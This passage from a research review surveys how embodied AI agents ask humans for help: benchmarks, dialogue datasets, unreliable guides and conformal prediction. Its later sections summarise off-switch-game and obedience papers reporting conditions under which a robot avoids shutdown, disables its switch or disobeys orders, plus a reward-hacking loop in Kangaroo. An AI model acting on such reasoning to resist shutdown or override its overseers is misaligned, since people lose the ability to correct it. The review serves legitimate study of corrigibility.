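| Open questions, candidates collected first | 13.3 | 4.0 | 467.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions that split the candidates | 17.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |

Telling apart five equally likely candidates takes at least 2.4 yes-or-no questions on average (a calculation, not a figure from the paper). The agent sometimes finds fewer than five, so 2.3 is close to the best possible. The agent still failed in 83% of tasks. Efficient questions can't help if it never finds the right cabinet or misjudges the cabinet's appearance.

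### Vague instructions and current models

An instruction can be short without being ambiguous. "Heat the bread" leaves out the microwave, but a person in the kitchen would know what to do. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions in *VAGUEBENCH* with 1,303 pairs of detailed and shortened versions. They kept a pair only if three people independently agreed that the short version had the same meaning and was unambiguous.

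All six agents did worse with the short versions, and their success rates fell by an average of 8 percentage points, or about a fifth. GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to 39.5%, and the share of tasks in which it produced an empty plan rose from 10.3% to 18.9%. In a small test with a robot arm, successes fell from five out of ten trials to one. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable than the ones tested and may handle the short versions better.

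Agents should not need to ask questions in these tasks, and Qu and colleagues did not measure whether they asked for help. An agent has to recognise when a missing detail matters, because one that treats every short instruction as ambiguous would bother people with questions whose answers are obvious.

*CLEAT* (2026), a method for training text-based agents to ask questions, was tested on both vague and clear instructions. Its agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how often they judged correctly overall, because some also asked when they didn't need to.

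Models that have not been trained to ask for clarification tend to guess when an instruction is ambiguous. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, a prompted model answered most ambiguous questions directly and got them wrong. *CLARA* (2026) reports that current vision-language models rarely ask for clarification on their own and overestimate how much they know. In *AmbiBench* (2026), the phone agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions but none with ambiguous ones. Weaker agents that could ask the user did better on the ambiguous tasks. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds, built on Google's Gemini, that can ask clarifying questions, but an agent with this ability may not use it at the right times.

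### Language models as author, requester and judge

The main weakness of these experiments is that a language model usually writes the tasks, the answers or the reward. In Ask-to-Act, Llama-3's lists determine which questions earn a reward, and the researchers used the same output to build the program that answers the agent's questions in training and testing. If Llama-3 leaves out a good question, the agent gets no reward for asking it. The success rate is more trustworthy than any score for the questions because it depends on whether the right object reaches the right place.

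In ESearch-R1, one version of Gemini wrote the ambiguous instructions and a later one graded the agent's reasoning. *SpeakRL* (2025), a method for training text-based agents, also uses a language model to judge the quality of questions and bases the reward on its judgments. An agent trained this way can learn to ask questions that the model rates highly even if a person would find them unclear.

One way to rely less on such verdicts is to measure what an answer contributes. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards questions by how informative they are. This reward gives no signal when the agent asks nothing, so the method adds a bonus for asking about requests known to be ambiguous, much like the early bonus in the *Roadmap*. The answers still come from a simulated user with access to the hidden intention behind the request.

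Real requesters may have forgotten where they left the cup, call a turquoise cup blue, or not mind which one they get. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains agents for people who describe their needs incompletely, but its users are also simulated. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect rewards written by language models to become less accurate once agents can ask whatever they like. They leave open how accurate these rewards must be for training to work.

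## Evidence from people: recorded dialogues, user trials and robots

Researchers have recorded thousands of conversations in which one person guides another through a simulated house. But when they test an agent on such a task, a program usually answers its questions. People did help the agent in two small trials, Ask4Help and Collaborative Instance Navigation, but they either took over its movements or described the object it was looking for, and in neither trial did they give it verbal directions.

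### People guiding people

Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, built the CVDN (Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation) collection by paying pairs of online workers to search the photographed homes of Matterport3D together. One worker, the Navigator, received a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant", which matched two to four rooms. The Navigator could walk, type a question, or guess that the current room was the goal. The other worker, the Oracle, answered the questions.

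*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) recorded household chores such as making coffee in the AI2-THOR simulator. A Commander knows the task and can look up where things are, while a Follower does the work. *DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025) used the Matterport homes again but hid the Navigator's position from the guide, so the guide is like a friend on the phone with someone who is lost.

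| | CVDN | TEACh | DialNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks, who answers | Navigator, Oracle | Follower, Commander | Navigator, Guide |
| Dialogues | 2,050 | 3,047 | 2,231 |
| What the guide sees | The Navigator's view and the next five steps of the shortest route | Both people's views, a map, object locations and the steps of the task | The layout of the house, but not the Navigator |
| Average length | About 3 questions with answers | 8.4 messages from the Commander, 5.3 from the Follower | 1.9 questions with answers |

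People asked sparingly in CVDN. A search took 25 steps on average, with a question about every seven steps, and in about 5% of searches the Navigator found the room by luck without asking anything. A question doesn't always mean that the person felt lost, because a wrong guess forced the Navigator to ask. TEACh is even harder to read as a record of requests for help, because the Follower learns the task only from the Commander, who can also write at any time without being asked.

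People wrote longer, more descriptive questions when their guide could not see what they saw. CVDN questions averaged about 11 words (calculated from the published averages) and DialNav questions nearly 28. In a sample of 100 CVDN dialogues, 23% of the Navigators' messages were no more specific than "Ok, now where?", which is enough for a guide who is looking at the same picture. In a similar sample from DialNav, 97% of first questions described the surroundings, but 15% of the guides still needed clarification before they could locate the Navigator. One asked whether a swimming pool was in view.

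### How agents trained on the dialogues performed

The CVDN agent does not ask questions. Thomason and colleagues cut the dialogues into 7,415 stretches, each running from one exchange to the next. The agent starts where the Navigator stood, reads the conversation up to that point and tries to get closer to the goal room. These are the results in unseen test houses:

| What the agent receives | Progress towards the goal (metres) |
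|---|---|
| Nothing (random walk) | 0.83 |
| Camera images | 1.74 |
| Images and the name of the object | 1.90 |
| The same, plus the last answer | 2.05 |
| The same, plus the question before it | 2.27 |
| The same, plus all earlier exchanges | 2.35 |
| For comparison, people | about 8.5 |

Given the whole conversation, the agent got less than half a metre further than it did with only the name of the object. People covered more than three times the distance with the same words, so the agent failed to use most of the information in the answers.

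The recorded walks were also imperfect training examples, since people sometimes walked away from the goal. The agent did best when it learned from a person's walk only where that walk passed the end of the five steps shown to the Oracle, and from those five steps otherwise.

In TEACh's hardest test, programs play both the Commander and the Follower. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports a success rate of nearly 0% for a trained Follower whose Commander was a simple program that sent it the text of the next subgoal. Pairs of people completed about three-quarters of their sessions.

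Han and colleagues also trained models for both roles. The Navigator decides when to ask by imitating when people asked, then writes a question describing what is in view. The Guide estimates the Navigator's position from that description and writes directions from there.

| | Success in training houses (%) | Success in unseen test houses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | 18.2 | 12.7 |
| Dialogue | 27.0 | 11.9 |
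| Dialogue, with the Guide told the Navigator's position | 31.4 | 17.3 |

In unseen houses, dialogue didn't help. The Guide model's estimate of the Navigator's position was off by 23 metres on average, while the shortest route to the goal averages 31 metres across the whole collection. Directions based on an error that large can easily be worse than none. Giving the Guide the true position added 5.4 points, which roughly measures how much scripted guides gain from always knowing where the agent is.

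When a general language model, Llama-3.1, wrote the answers, success in the training houses fell from 27.0% to 22.2%, even though the answers' fluency score rose from 6.8 to 9.0 out of 10. Llama-3.1 also gave the fluency scores, so the rise in fluency deserves less trust than the fall in success.

Han and colleagues suspect that their collection is too small for agents to cope with new houses. It cost about $7,500, and every dialogue needs two people at once, with one often waiting for the other. A follow-up, *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026), adds dialogues generated by a program.

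### Why a recording cannot answer a new question

A recorded dialogue contains answers only for the places where the Navigator asked for help. For example, a Navigator might ask the way from a bathroom, and the Oracle might reply "go through the door next to the green towel". If an agent trained on this dialogue takes a different turn and asks from the kitchen, the recording has no answer for that location, and the bathroom answer doesn't help because the kitchen has no green towel. More than 90% of the sampled CVDN dialogues contain words that depend in this way on where the person stood and which way they faced.

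The agent may also ask a different question from the same spot. When one Navigator asked whether to turn left down the hallway, the Oracle answered only "ya", which would not help an agent that had asked a different question.

CVDN's test avoids the difficulty by putting the agent back on the recorded path at the start of every stretch. It can therefore measure how well an agent follows human directions, but not whether the agent asks at the right time. Testing the timing requires new answers. *RMM* (2020) trained a model on the CVDN dialogues to play the guide, as DialNav later did with its own recordings. The guide is then a program again, and although it words its answers somewhat as people do, its mistakes, such as misplacing the Navigator by 23 metres, may differ from theirs.

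The recorded timing is also limited because it reflects what confused a person. Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019) argue in *Just Ask* that an agent's questions should depend on what confuses the agent, which may be different. A person who recognises a kitchen at a glance never asks where it is, so an agent that copies this person's timing won't ask either, even if it cannot tell the kitchen from the laundry.

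### Just Ask: a simulated user who makes mistakes

In *Just Ask*, from Amazon's Alexa AI group, the "user" that answered the agent was a program, not a person. It knew the shortest path and replied with the next move. The study is easily mistaken for a trial with people because the paper calls one of its methods "human-guided exploration", and VentureBeat wrote that the researchers tuned an agent on "human interaction data".

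The agent follows written directions from Room-to-Room and can ask what to do next. One version asks whenever the probabilities of its two most likely moves are too close. The other learns when to ask from rewards, with a penalty for each question. Without help, the agent succeeded in 47.1% of tasks in unseen homes. The first version raised this to 63.3% with about one question per task and to 80.7% with two.

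The experiment is still useful here because Chi and colleagues made the simulated user err as a person might. With a set probability, it named a wrong move, usually one close to the right direction. The table gives success rates in unseen homes, with questions per task in brackets.

| Chance of a wrong answer (%) | Asks when unsure | Learned from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7% (1.99) | 73.2% (1.92) |
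| 10 | 74.3% (1.99) | 73.1% (2.25) |
| 20 | 68.8% (1.99) | 73.1% (2.69) |
| 30 | 61.9% (1.99) | 73.2% (3.55) |
| 40 | 56.2% (1.94) | 72.2% (4.44) |

The agent with the fixed trigger lost more than 24 points as the answers got worse. The reward-trained agent lost only one, but it asked more than twice as many questions. A real person who often gave wrong directions would therefore be asked for directions most often.

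Chi and colleagues also used the answers to train the agent further. After it had worked through 1,500 instructions in the unseen homes with help, they trained it on the corrected routes and tested it without help on other routes in the same homes. It succeeded in 55.4% of these tasks, compared with 50.4% for an earlier method that explores the homes without a user. A household robot could plausibly come to need less help this way, though the teacher in the experiment gave wrong or impatient answers only when the researchers told it to.

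### Collaborative Instance Navigation: 20 people at the keyboard

Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues (2024) compared simulated users with real ones in *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation*. The user types only "Find the picture", and the house contains about five other pictures on average. To work out which one the user means, the agent asks about the object and never about the route.

When the agent sees a candidate object, it first questions its own vision model about the details and discards those with uncertain answers. A language model then scores how well the remaining description fits what the person has said so far. The agent stops at the object if the score is 7 or more and moves on if it is below 5. Otherwise it asks the person an open question, for up to four rounds. In a separate test, adding the self-questioning and the rule for moving on to a simpler agent raised success from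 9.2% to 14.5% and cut the number of questions from 3.6 to 1.7.

In the main tests, a vision-language model with a sharp picture of the target plays the requester. For the trial with people, Taioli and colleagues recruited 20 participants, who each took part in two searches and answered through a chat window. The same 40 searches with the simulated user gave these results:

| Who answers | Success (%) | SPL (%) | Questions per successful search |
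|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 42.5 | 15.5 | 1.10 |
| Real people | 42.5 | 17.4 | 1.29 |

(Success is much higher than the 7% to 14% of the main tests because the researchers chose searches in which the agent could detect the target.)

Taioli and colleagues conclude that the simulation is reliable. The result supports using it for this kind of question, but 40 searches is a small sample. Each success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points (calculated here, not reported in the paper), so the trial could have missed a sizeable difference. It also made people more like the simulated user by giving them an image of the target to look at, whereas someone who wants a picture fetched from another room has to describe it from memory.

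In Ask4Help, success fell by six points when people took over steering the agent from a program. People have more room for error when steering than when saying whether a frame is black. A newer test, *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (2026), scores the agent's questions separately from its navigation, so researchers can see whether a change of user affects the questions or the navigation.

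### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested a method called KnowNo on physical robots. The robot stands at a table or a kitchen counter and receives an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists four possible next actions, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. These probabilities are often overconfident, so acting only on options rated above a fixed threshold such as 90% would not guarantee that the robot is right 90% of the time.

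KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases with known answers. In an invented example, the designers want the right option to be on the robot's shortlist at least 80% of the time. They collect nine past instructions and note the probability that the model gave to the right action in each:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

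With $N$ past cases and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the method counts down this list to position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth value is 0.30. From now on, the shortlist contains every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are on the list and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is on the list and the robot acts.

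This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability the model assigns to its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the first eight, which puts it at or above the threshold. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. A poor model produces a lower threshold, longer shortlists and more questions, but the right option is still on the list as often as promised.

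The guarantee holds on average over cases. In up to 20% of them, the right option may be missing, and if the model is confident and wrong, the robot acts without asking. The basic version also averages over the choice of past cases. Ren and colleagues therefore collected 400 examples and made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guaranteed rate holds in later use with 99% probability. For tasks with several steps, they extend the guarantee to the whole task by using the lowest probability the model assigned to the right action at any step.

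| | Sorting food on a table | Clearing a kitchen counter |
|---|---|---|
| Target (%) | 75 | 85 |
| Right plan (%) | 76 | 87 |
| Task completed (%) | 74 | 76 |
| Task completed without asking (%) | 38 | 51 |
| How often the robot asked | In 58% of steps and 92% of tasks | In 67% of tasks |

The plans met their targets. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee covers the choice of action but not whether the gripper holds on to the bottle. The guarantee also applies only if the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly.

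The robot had to ask often to meet KnowNo's guarantee. A simpler method, which adds options to the shortlist until their probabilities reach a set total, asked more often than KnowNo in the kitchen tasks, requesting help in 81% of them. But KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks, and its guarantee does not limit how many questions a person receives.

Ren and colleagues' method also relies on the helper always picking the right option. In the sorting test, they simulated the person's tastes, such as a preference for fruit over doughnuts. The experiments used real robots but did not measure how people answer. They also did not test search, since the robot already stood in front of everything it needed. The guarantee no longer applies if an agent is in an unfamiliar house unlike those its past cases came from. The researchers suggest collecting examples in the user's own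 home. Labelling 400 examples took them between one and a half and four hours.

*Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) also deals with objects in view, for example when someone says "Give me the mug" and there are several. The robot asks questions until the instruction is unambiguous, then starts to move. This works when every mug is visible on a table, but in a search the agent has to find the mugs first.

### Questions from working assistants

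Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of real-world interactions with agents, including its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a third-party summary of the study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This shows that a widely used agent asks questions unprompted, but it doesn't test asking for directions. Unlike a guide who knows the way, the person replying has usually not solved the problem already and may still be deciding what they want. A count of questions also doesn't show how the same task would have gone without them, which the experiments with blocked or random answers measured.

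### Delay, vagueness, error and fatigue

A scripted guide replies at once, but a person may be in another room and take longer. None of these experiments measured how waiting affects an agent. DialNav sessions averaged eight minutes and fewer than two exchanges, but that time includes walking and typing. Asking saves 38.9 steps on the 10-by-10 grid, so an agent that stands still while it waits would lose that benefit if the reply took about 39 steps longer. An agent that keeps searching loses less time, but it will have left the place the answer describes by the time the answer comes.

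DialNav's agents gained 5.4 points when the Guide knew the Navigator's position, which shows how much an unclear description can hurt performance, at least between programs. DialNav's human Navigators, unlike its agents, could question an unclear direction. They did so in 13% of their later turns, for example to check whether "sharp left" meant between the stove and the table. HANNA's agent also worked with human-written directions but had no way to question them.

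Human guides also make mistakes. About one in eight of the sampled CVDN dialogues contains a correction, such as an Oracle apologizing for saying left instead of right. The evidence on how wrong answers affect an agent comes from *Just Ask*, which used a simulated user whose errors were independent of one another and never corrected. But a real guide who wrongly believes that the kitchen is upstairs will repeat the mistake however often the agent asks.

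Researchers have not tested whether people tire of answering an agent's questions. Each participant in the trial by Taioli and colleagues took part in only two searches and answered one or two questions in each successful search. ESearch-R1's simulated requester became less helpful with every question, but its designers chose the rate of decline. To measure fatigue, researchers would need the same people to answer an agent's questions for days, in their own homes, while trying to do something else.

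## How far an agent should follow the answers

An agent can ask a guide for information and follow the reply without letting the guide decide its goals. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station will probably follow his directions. If he then tells her to cancel her trip and go home, she'll ignore him, because asking for directions didn't give him authority over her plans.

### Information and authority

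On the 10-by-10 grid, asking and following both bring the apple sooner, so training on reward encourages both, but it doesn't encourage the agent to accept authority. Suppose the guide answers a request with "stop searching". The agent gets no apple if it obeys, but finds one after 50 steps on average if it ignores the guide and sweeps the grid. An agent rewarded only for apples has no reason to treat an order to stop differently from any other reply that doesn't lead to one. If the agent has also learned to judge guides by their results, each such order will lower its trust in the guide.

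A guide can take over an agent's movements without having authority over it. In Ask4Help, the expert chose the next action, but the agent decided when the expert's turn began and ended. During training in VNLA, the teacher made the moves after each request, so the agent couldn't practise obeying or refusing. In the *Roadmap*, people have power over the machine because they control its reward, and Mikolov and colleagues transfer that control from the Teacher to the users.

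Some designers deliberately limit what an adviser can do. In *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), a robot consults a language model when its search stalls, for example because it keeps exploring the same places. The model can suggest a promising region or direction, but it can't steer the robot. A supervising program interprets the suggestion, and a navigation program turns it into a goal that the robot can reach.

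### What a guide that is always right teaches

In most experiments so far, the guide's replies were correct by construction, so doubting them never increased the agent's reward. If the directions and the camera seem to disagree, the agent has probably misread one of them, and the best policy is to keep following the directions.

Recent experiments still use guides of this kind. *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-6 Astra as both navigator and guide, in separate sessions. The guide received the navigator's position, the target's location and the shortest route, and put them into words. The navigator completed 86 of 100 Room-to-Room tasks in continuous space without asking, and all 100 when it could ask. It looked at the result of each move, so it could in principle have noticed a bad direction, but the test was not designed to produce any.

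A single reply can have a large effect on a search. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) describes two runs of the same task. The agent that couldn't ask searched several plausible rooms but settled on the wrong wing of the building. The agent that could ask asked one question at a junction, was told to go past the dining area, and soon reached the right room. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of the average benefit. A wrong reply could presumably have just as large an effect.

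Replies that researchers believe to be correct may also contain mistakes. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* reports that evaluators found problems, including invented and imprecise details, in over half of the target descriptions in CoIN-Bench, an earlier test for agents that ask about objects. The rate was 2% for descriptions in the paper's new test. A guide that accurately reports a faulty description will still mislead the agent.

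### An unreliable guide on the grid

The grid example can show how often a guide has to be right. Suppose that wrong directions send the agent to a random cell. When it finds no apple there, it walks back to the corner and sweeps the grid. The question and answer take 2 steps, the two walks take 9.1 each and the sweep takes 50, a total of about 70.2 steps. With correct directions, the total is 11.1. If the guide is right with probability $p$, asking is faster than sweeping when

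$$p > \frac{T_{\text{wrong}} - T_{\text{search}}}{T_{\text{wrong}} - T_{\text{right}}} = \frac{70.2 - 50}{70.2 - 11.1} \approx 0.34.$$

Asking therefore pays only when the guide is right more than about 34% of the time. (This calculation and its variations below are worked examples and come from none of the papers.) The threshold is low because a correct answer saves 38.9 steps and a wrong one wastes only 20.2. If requests carry a price, the guide has to be more reliable:

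| How often the guide is right (%) | Average steps per apple when asking | Highest price at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 40.6 | 0.19 |
| 34 | about 50 | about 0 |
| 20 | 58.4 | never pays |

The threshold also depends on the kind of mistake the guide makes. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) uses teachers whose wrong advice is always the worst available action. On the grid, a similar guide would send the agent to the far corner, 18 moves away, whenever it was wrong. The guide would have to be right about 49% of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

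If the guide's mistakes are independent, the agent can do better by asking again wherever it finds no apple. Each further attempt takes about 8.6 steps, and with repeated asking, the guide is worth consulting as long as it is right more than about 18% of the time. This is why the reward-trained agent in *Just Ask* coped with a bad guide by asking it more often. Asking again doesn't help if the guide repeats the same mistake.

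An agent that doesn't know how accurate its guide is can learn from the results. In an invented example, half of all guides are right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. After one wrong reply, the probability that the guide is good falls from 50% to 11%, and the expected accuracy of the next reply is 28%. That is below 34%, so an agent that plans only for the next apple will stop asking. It then gets no more replies, so it can't find out whether the guide was good and the wrong reply was bad luck.

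*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) presents a framework in which an agent holds beliefs about both the world and the type of adviser it has, and updates them as it goes along. The agent can also request a suggestion, but each request carries a penalty. An agent that plans ahead can value a request partly for what the reply will show about the adviser.

### Experiments with wrong and misleading advice

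Liu and colleagues tested their Ask-AC agents with an adviser that sometimes returned a random action. The agents did at least as well as agents without help as long as the adviser gave its own answer, rather than a random one, more than 40% of the time. The true share of good advice was somewhat higher, because a random action can be right by chance. With a worse adviser, the agents asked less and less because asking no longer led to reward, but they never checked whether a particular reply was right.

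Ten people also took turns as advisers while agents learned to fetch a key and open a door. Agents with weaker human advisers learned more slowly at first, but all eventually did well. Liu and colleagues noticed that people's concentration often declined during a session. Some people made mistakes late in the session, and their agents' performance dropped slightly. This is preliminary evidence of fatigue, although the experiment was not designed to measure it.

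An agent with several advisers can learn how far to trust each of them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) deals with experts who compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better. The model gives expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and predicts that the expert will prefer the first with probability

$$\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R),$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward between the two and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. During training, trust in a reliable expert rises, while trust in one who answers at random drifts back to zero. A negative value would mean that the expert tends to prefer the worse option, and the agent could then learn by reversing the answers. Directions work the same way, since a guide who always confuses left and right is as useful as a perfect one to an agent that has noticed. But the agent needs enough replies from the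 same guide to notice, and it may meet a stranger only once.

An agent can look for mistakes in the reply instead of rating the guide. *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024) describes mistakes that people are likely to make, such as swapping left and right or misremembering which room or object lies on the route. *I2EDL* (2024) uses a detector for such mistakes to decide when to ask. The agent asks the user whether the doubtful word is correct, and the user can reply with the right one. Checking one word takes the user less effort than describing the route again. However, the agent can catch a mistake only if the directions conflict with what it sees, so it would miss a plausible route to the wrong kitchen.

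Current navigators are still sensitive to bad input. *NavTrust* (2026) corrupted the instructions and camera data of seven recent systems, and their performance fell substantially. It also tested four ways of making the systems more robust and reported an improvement on a real robot. These systems receive their instructions at the start, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they could ask about a suspicious instruction.

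Good advice can also do harm if the way it is built into an agent makes following it a goal in itself. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers advised an agent in the video game *Kangaroo* to go up whenever it was on a ladder. This was sound information about how to reach the top, but they built it in by raising the estimated value of climbing. The agent began to climb down ladders on purpose so that it could climb up again. The potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues is meant to prevent such loops.

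### The off-switch game

The strongest formal argument for letting someone else decide comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to allow it.

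Suppose a robot is considering an act that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and -10 otherwise (figures chosen for this example). Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person always knows which case applies, they will allow the good act and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. The robot gains by deferring because the person's decision gives it information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this gain to the value of information, which can't be negative for someone who uses the information well.

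If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e,$$

which is more than 2 as long as $e$ is below 0.4. The robot's own best guess would be wrong 40% of the time, so with equal gains and losses it should defer whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure the act is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

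For a robot whose belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an act of value $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track the act's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

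The people in this model don't err at a flat rate. They make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, according to

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$, the person is wrong about 12% of the time when the act is worth +10 or -10, and about 45% of the time when it is worth +1 or -1. The robot should defer in the first case, where deferring is worth about 4.8 and acting is worth 2. In the second case, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring only 0.15, so it should decide for itself. (These are also worked figures.)

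This argument depends on the robot being uncertain about what the person wants. An agent trained to find apples or mugs doesn't have that uncertainty, because its reward has fixed its goal. It is uncertain only about where things are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of its action's value has a reason to defer only if the person never errs. Training an agent to ask where the mugs are therefore doesn't give it a reason to let a fallible person call off the search. An agent that asks *which* mug the requester wants is more like the robot in the off-switch game, because only the requester can answer that question.

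Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies defers more but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the game has only one round and that the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

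### Obeying orders or inferring aims

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can choose whether to follow it. The person giving the orders knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The paper compares a robot that obeys every order with one that uses the orders as evidence to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

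If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well as the obedient one at every step. The two behave identically only if the person never errs. The second robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Its long-run advantage is larger when the person errs more often, but it also learns more slowly because that person's orders are less reliable.

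The result can reverse when the model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a household robot might have learned that its owner likes short routes. She has just washed the floor along the short route, so she tells the robot to take the long way round. The robot's model covers only distance, so it treats her order as a mistake and crosses the clean floor. An obedient robot would have served her better. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

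Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and works out whether it would have followed each order if that order had come first. A robot that has an adequate model and uses their simplest estimation method should follow nearly every first order. If the robot would have refused many of them, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. They advise eventually aiming for robots that choose when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

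*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) shows that an agent can serve someone's aims without receiving orders. The researchers trained two agents to collect one of two kinds of object on a small grid. Only the first agent knew which kind to collect, and the second, the assistant, had to infer it from the first one's behaviour. When each of its moves carried a penalty, the first agent scored 1.2 alone and 3.6 with the assistant. With an assistant that knew the aim from the start, it scored 4.0. In a later test, people who took the first agent's place also scored significantly higher with an assistant than alone. But there were only two possible aims, and the assistant had encountered both in training, so the experiment did not test the difficulty that worries Milli and colleagues most.

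Later work has added conditions to the off-switch result. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot does. The robot's best policy is then sometimes to avoid being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, a robot that can see that the stairs are clear may do better to carry on than to consult someone who can't see them and would sensibly tell it to stop. Surprisingly, the paper finds that allowing limited communication can make the robot defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the original argument by finding that, if the person is not fully rational, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences will disable its switch. A robot that is uncertain may leave the switch alone, but isn't guaranteed to.

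All of these results assume that the robot is trying to benefit the person. They don't show how to train a robot to have that aim, and rewarding it for finding mugs doesn't give it that aim.

### Does asking make an agent dependent?

An agent that can always get help may hand over work it could have learned to do, as happened in *Good Time to Ask*. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) may show a milder case, in a simulated four-legged robot that sees only part of its situation. The robot's average reward per episode was about 2,500 with advice from a network trained on the full version of the task, compared with about 1,400 without the advice. The gap may partly reflect the value of the information itself, since the adviser had learned the task under easier conditions.

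Agents can learn from asking for help without becoming dependent on it. On average, the Ask-AC agents reached the same performance as unaided agents with about a fifth of the practice. They made 11.5% as many requests as agents that received advice at every step. When Liu and colleagues removed the option to ask during the final tests, the agents still did about as well as those trained with constant advice.

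Practice can teach an agent skills it would otherwise need a guide for, but not facts that change from house to house. The agent can instead remember the answers it gets in each house. Sheng and colleagues let their navigator keep notes, images and conversations from its first visit, then sent it on the same 100 tasks again without a guide. It succeeded in all of them, and its SPL rose from 82.2% to 93.3% because it no longer had to explore. If the guide was wrong, an agent with memory may rely on the mistake long after the conversation, but this system lets the agent correct its notes when it sees something that contradicts them.

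Withdrawing help to make agents less dependent on it also has a drawback. Kolb and colleagues found that their agents, once used to working alone, often did worse when given guidance they had not requested.

### Why one price does not fit every mistake

The opposite worry is that an agent will learn not to ask because questions lower its reward. If the penalty for asking reflects the guide's time and the reward reflects everything that can go wrong, the agent rightly drops only the requests that aren't worth making. In search tasks, though, the reward usually covers only success and time, so a wrong turn and a fall down the stairs may both count only as a slower or failed search.

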